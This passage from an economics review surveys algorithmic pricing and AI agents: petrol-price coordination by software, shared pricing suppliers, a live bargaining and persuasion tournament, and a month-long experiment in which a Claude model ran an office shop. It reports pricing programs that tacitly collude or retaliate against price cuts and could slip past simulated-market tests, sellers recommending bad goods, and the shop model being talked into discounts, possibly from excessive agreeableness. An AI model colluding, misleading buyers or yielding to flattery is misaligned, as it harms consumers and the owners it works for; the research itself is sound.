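People do not necessarily learn to coordinate prices faster than algorithms do. Frick compares the German delay with a study by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, in which human price-setters also took a couple of years to learn to collude. In a 2026 seminar, Byrne described a petrol market that took five years to move from one pricing pattern to another. The firms bargained over profit shares by using their posted prices as offers and counteroffers. They bargained for three years without a resolution and fought several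 kinds of price war. In Rubinstein's model the parties agree at once because each knows how the other will respond, but these firms had to learn that from each other's prices. A slow rise in margins is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a learning algorithm.

### Swedish stations with known software

Sweden's government ordered a study of its fuel markets, and the chains had to disclose which stations used which pricing software and when. Friberg (2024), in *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader* (Algorithmic pricing in fuel markets), uses this information to study petrol prices from January 2021 to August 2023. He distinguishes rule-based programs, which follow a programmer's instructions, from AI programs, which experiment and learn.

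Three of the four large chains used rule-based programs, but only a few stations, all in one chain, used AI. After switching to AI in 2022, these stations changed their prices much more often and by smaller amounts. Their margins were somewhat lower than those of comparable stations. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, adds that they charged relatively high prices when demand peaked in the afternoon, as one would expect if the program had learned when customers are least sensitive to price.

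This is consistent with the German result, where margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted. Friberg warns that the Swedish programs had little time to learn and had not yet competed with other AI programs.

His results for rule-based programs are more relevant to the German mechanism. In markets where a station had only one competitor within ten minutes' drive, stations with rule-based programs responded to price cuts faster than stations where people set the prices. Fast matching, the behaviour that looked most like punishment in Germany, therefore occurs in programs that do not learn.

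### One supplier for several competitors

If competitors buy their software from the same supplier, the usual model of separate agents playing a game may not apply. In the simulated two-firm market, a single program that maximised the firms' joint profit would set the monopoly price immediately. It would need no punishment rule, because neither firm would be choosing its own price.

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines this possibility for batteries that trade on electricity markets. Battery owners delegate bidding to outside companies, whose software decides how much to offer at each price. The study finds that a few of these companies control much of the bidding, and it argues that when owners use the same company, common information leads to correlated conduct. But it finds no sign of such conduct in the market for services that keep the grid's frequency stable.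 It also cites 2026 work by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim on rental housing, where a common pricing algorithm took competitors' profits into account when it set rents. A shared objective is the useful economic concept for such a program, and looking for threats between its customers would miss the cause of the high rents.

Competition authorities can obtain evidence that economists usually lack. Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026) recounts how Brazil's authority investigated Aprix, a company that sells pricing software to petrol stations. The authority opened its inquiry in 2021 after an anonymous complaint, gathered evidence for three years about how the software worked, and then settled the case. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could also test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that retaliate against price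 cuts. Such a test would miss a program that keeps its price high unconditionally, and might miss one that retaliates only against the partner it learned with.

### A live tournament

In live competitions, agents face opponents that the researcher did not choose, and the organisers can record every move. Galat and Rizoiu entered one such competition, GLEE, in August 2026 and report on it in *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026). In GLEE, agents play bargaining, buying-and-selling, and persuasion games against a changing pool of other agents and people.

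Galat and Rizoiu protected their main entry, Milton, by testing most changes on four other agents. They randomly assigned each game to the old or the new policy before the first move. All five agents chose their moves using rules and statistical estimates, not a language model, so the trials measure how the pool responds to a policy, not what a language model prefers.

The outcome measure is a percentile between 0 and 1 that ranks the agent's payoff against the payoffs of others in the same role and type of game, and adjusts for the opponent.

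| Change tested | Games without and with it | Effect on percentile | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and selling: prices based on learned acceptance rates | 10,595 and 10,573 | +0.071 | 0.064 to 0.077 |
| Bargaining: estimate the value of refusing from the offer refused | 1,097 and 1,165 | −0.022 | −0.043 to 0.000 |
| Bargaining: cap Milton's demands | 232 and 234 | −0.028 | −0.080 to 0.024 |

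Learned prices helped mainly when each side could see what the goods were worth to the other, and did no better than the old schedule when those values were hidden.

The cap limited Milton's demands to what the three best bargaining agents typically asked for, about 57 per cent of the money in a first offer and 58 per cent in a counteroffer. It shortened the talks from 4.5 rounds to 3.8, but Milton's share of the payoff rose by only 0.005, with a margin of error of 0.018. Milton presumably gained about as much from quicker deals as it lost by demanding less. The trial had too few games to rule out a modest gain or a larger loss, but it does not support the idea that an agent can match the top agents' results by copying their demands.

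The other bargaining change failed because opponents were becoming tougher while the agents collected their data, so the resulting model undervalued refusing an offer. The same named opponents accepted 45 per cent of nearly equal offers at one point and 33 per cent 18 hours later. Galat and Rizoiu found that predictions worked best when an observation lost half its weight every four hours, so a best response calculated from the previous day's games was already out of date.

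### Ratings and behaviour

GLEE converts the percentile z from each game into a score of 2000 + 8000(z − 0.5) and moves the agent's rating a small fraction of the way towards that score. Q-learning uses the same kind of update for its estimates, and both methods have the same weakness when the environment changes.

When the randomised trials ended on 28 August, Milton ranked 11th of 460 agents in bargaining, with a rating of 2,169. The next day it rose to 4th, with 2,431, and within another day it had lost nearly 400 points. It finished 96th of 488. Its bargaining policy had not changed, it still reached agreement in 99 per cent of games, and its average share of the payoff was still 0.49. The ratings of the four other agents rose and fell with Milton's. Only the pool of agents had changed, but an observer who saw only the leaderboard might have concluded that Milton's bargaining had improved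 and then worsened.

The agents' choices could also mislead an observer. Three times, Galat and Rizoiu discovered that software errors had kept an agent from following its intended policy. For about 32 hours, Milton played some of its buying and selling games with randomised settings meant only for the test agents. An economist who fitted a utility function to Milton's choices in those games would have mistaken the effects of the errors for its preferences.

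### Persuasion and repeated pressure

In the persuasion games, a seller knows whether each unit is of high or low quality and recommends it or not, and the buyer then decides whether to pay. Let p be the probability of high quality, v the value of a high-quality unit and c the price, and suppose that low-quality units are worth nothing. If the seller recommends every good unit and a fraction q of the bad ones, a rational buyer follows the recommendation as long as

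$$q\le\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{v}{c}-1\right)$$

For example, if half the units are good and v is three times the price, the right side is 2, so the buyer should follow recommendations even from a seller who recommends every unit. If v is one and a half times the price, the right side is 0.5, so a seller who recommends more than half of the bad units should lose all sales.

Galat and Rizoiu fixed their analysis plan in advance and randomly assigned five values of q, from 0 to 1, across 7,391 games of 20 rounds. Recommending everything raised the share of units sold from 0.613 to 0.807 where, in theory, buyers should tolerate it, and lowered the share by 0.067 where they should not. The formula therefore correctly predicted the direction of both changes, but the rise was only 52 per cent of that expected from fully rational buyers.

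The formula also leaves out how buyers react over time. Sellers who recommended everything made a sale in 78 per cent of first rounds, but by the sixth round this had fallen to 46 per cent, the same as for honest sellers. Wording made no clear difference. Sellers who said only "Yes" or "No" did as well as those who sent the standard message, and those who used persuasive language did slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error.

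### Prompt contests and a real shop

In a larger contest in 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors invited people around the world to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran well over 100,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents tended to do better, while dominant ones were good at claiming value. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so the association may arise because people who wrote warm prompts also wrote better prompts in other ways.

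Experiments with real goods have been smaller. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model was told to make a profit, but the shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

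Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating goals from planning errors arises here with real money at stake, and we cannot solve it from the sales records alone. A utility function inferred from these sales would give little weight to profit. But the model may have had profit as a goal and managed the shop badly, or its training as a helpful assistant may have made it too likely to agree with customers, as Anthropic suspected.
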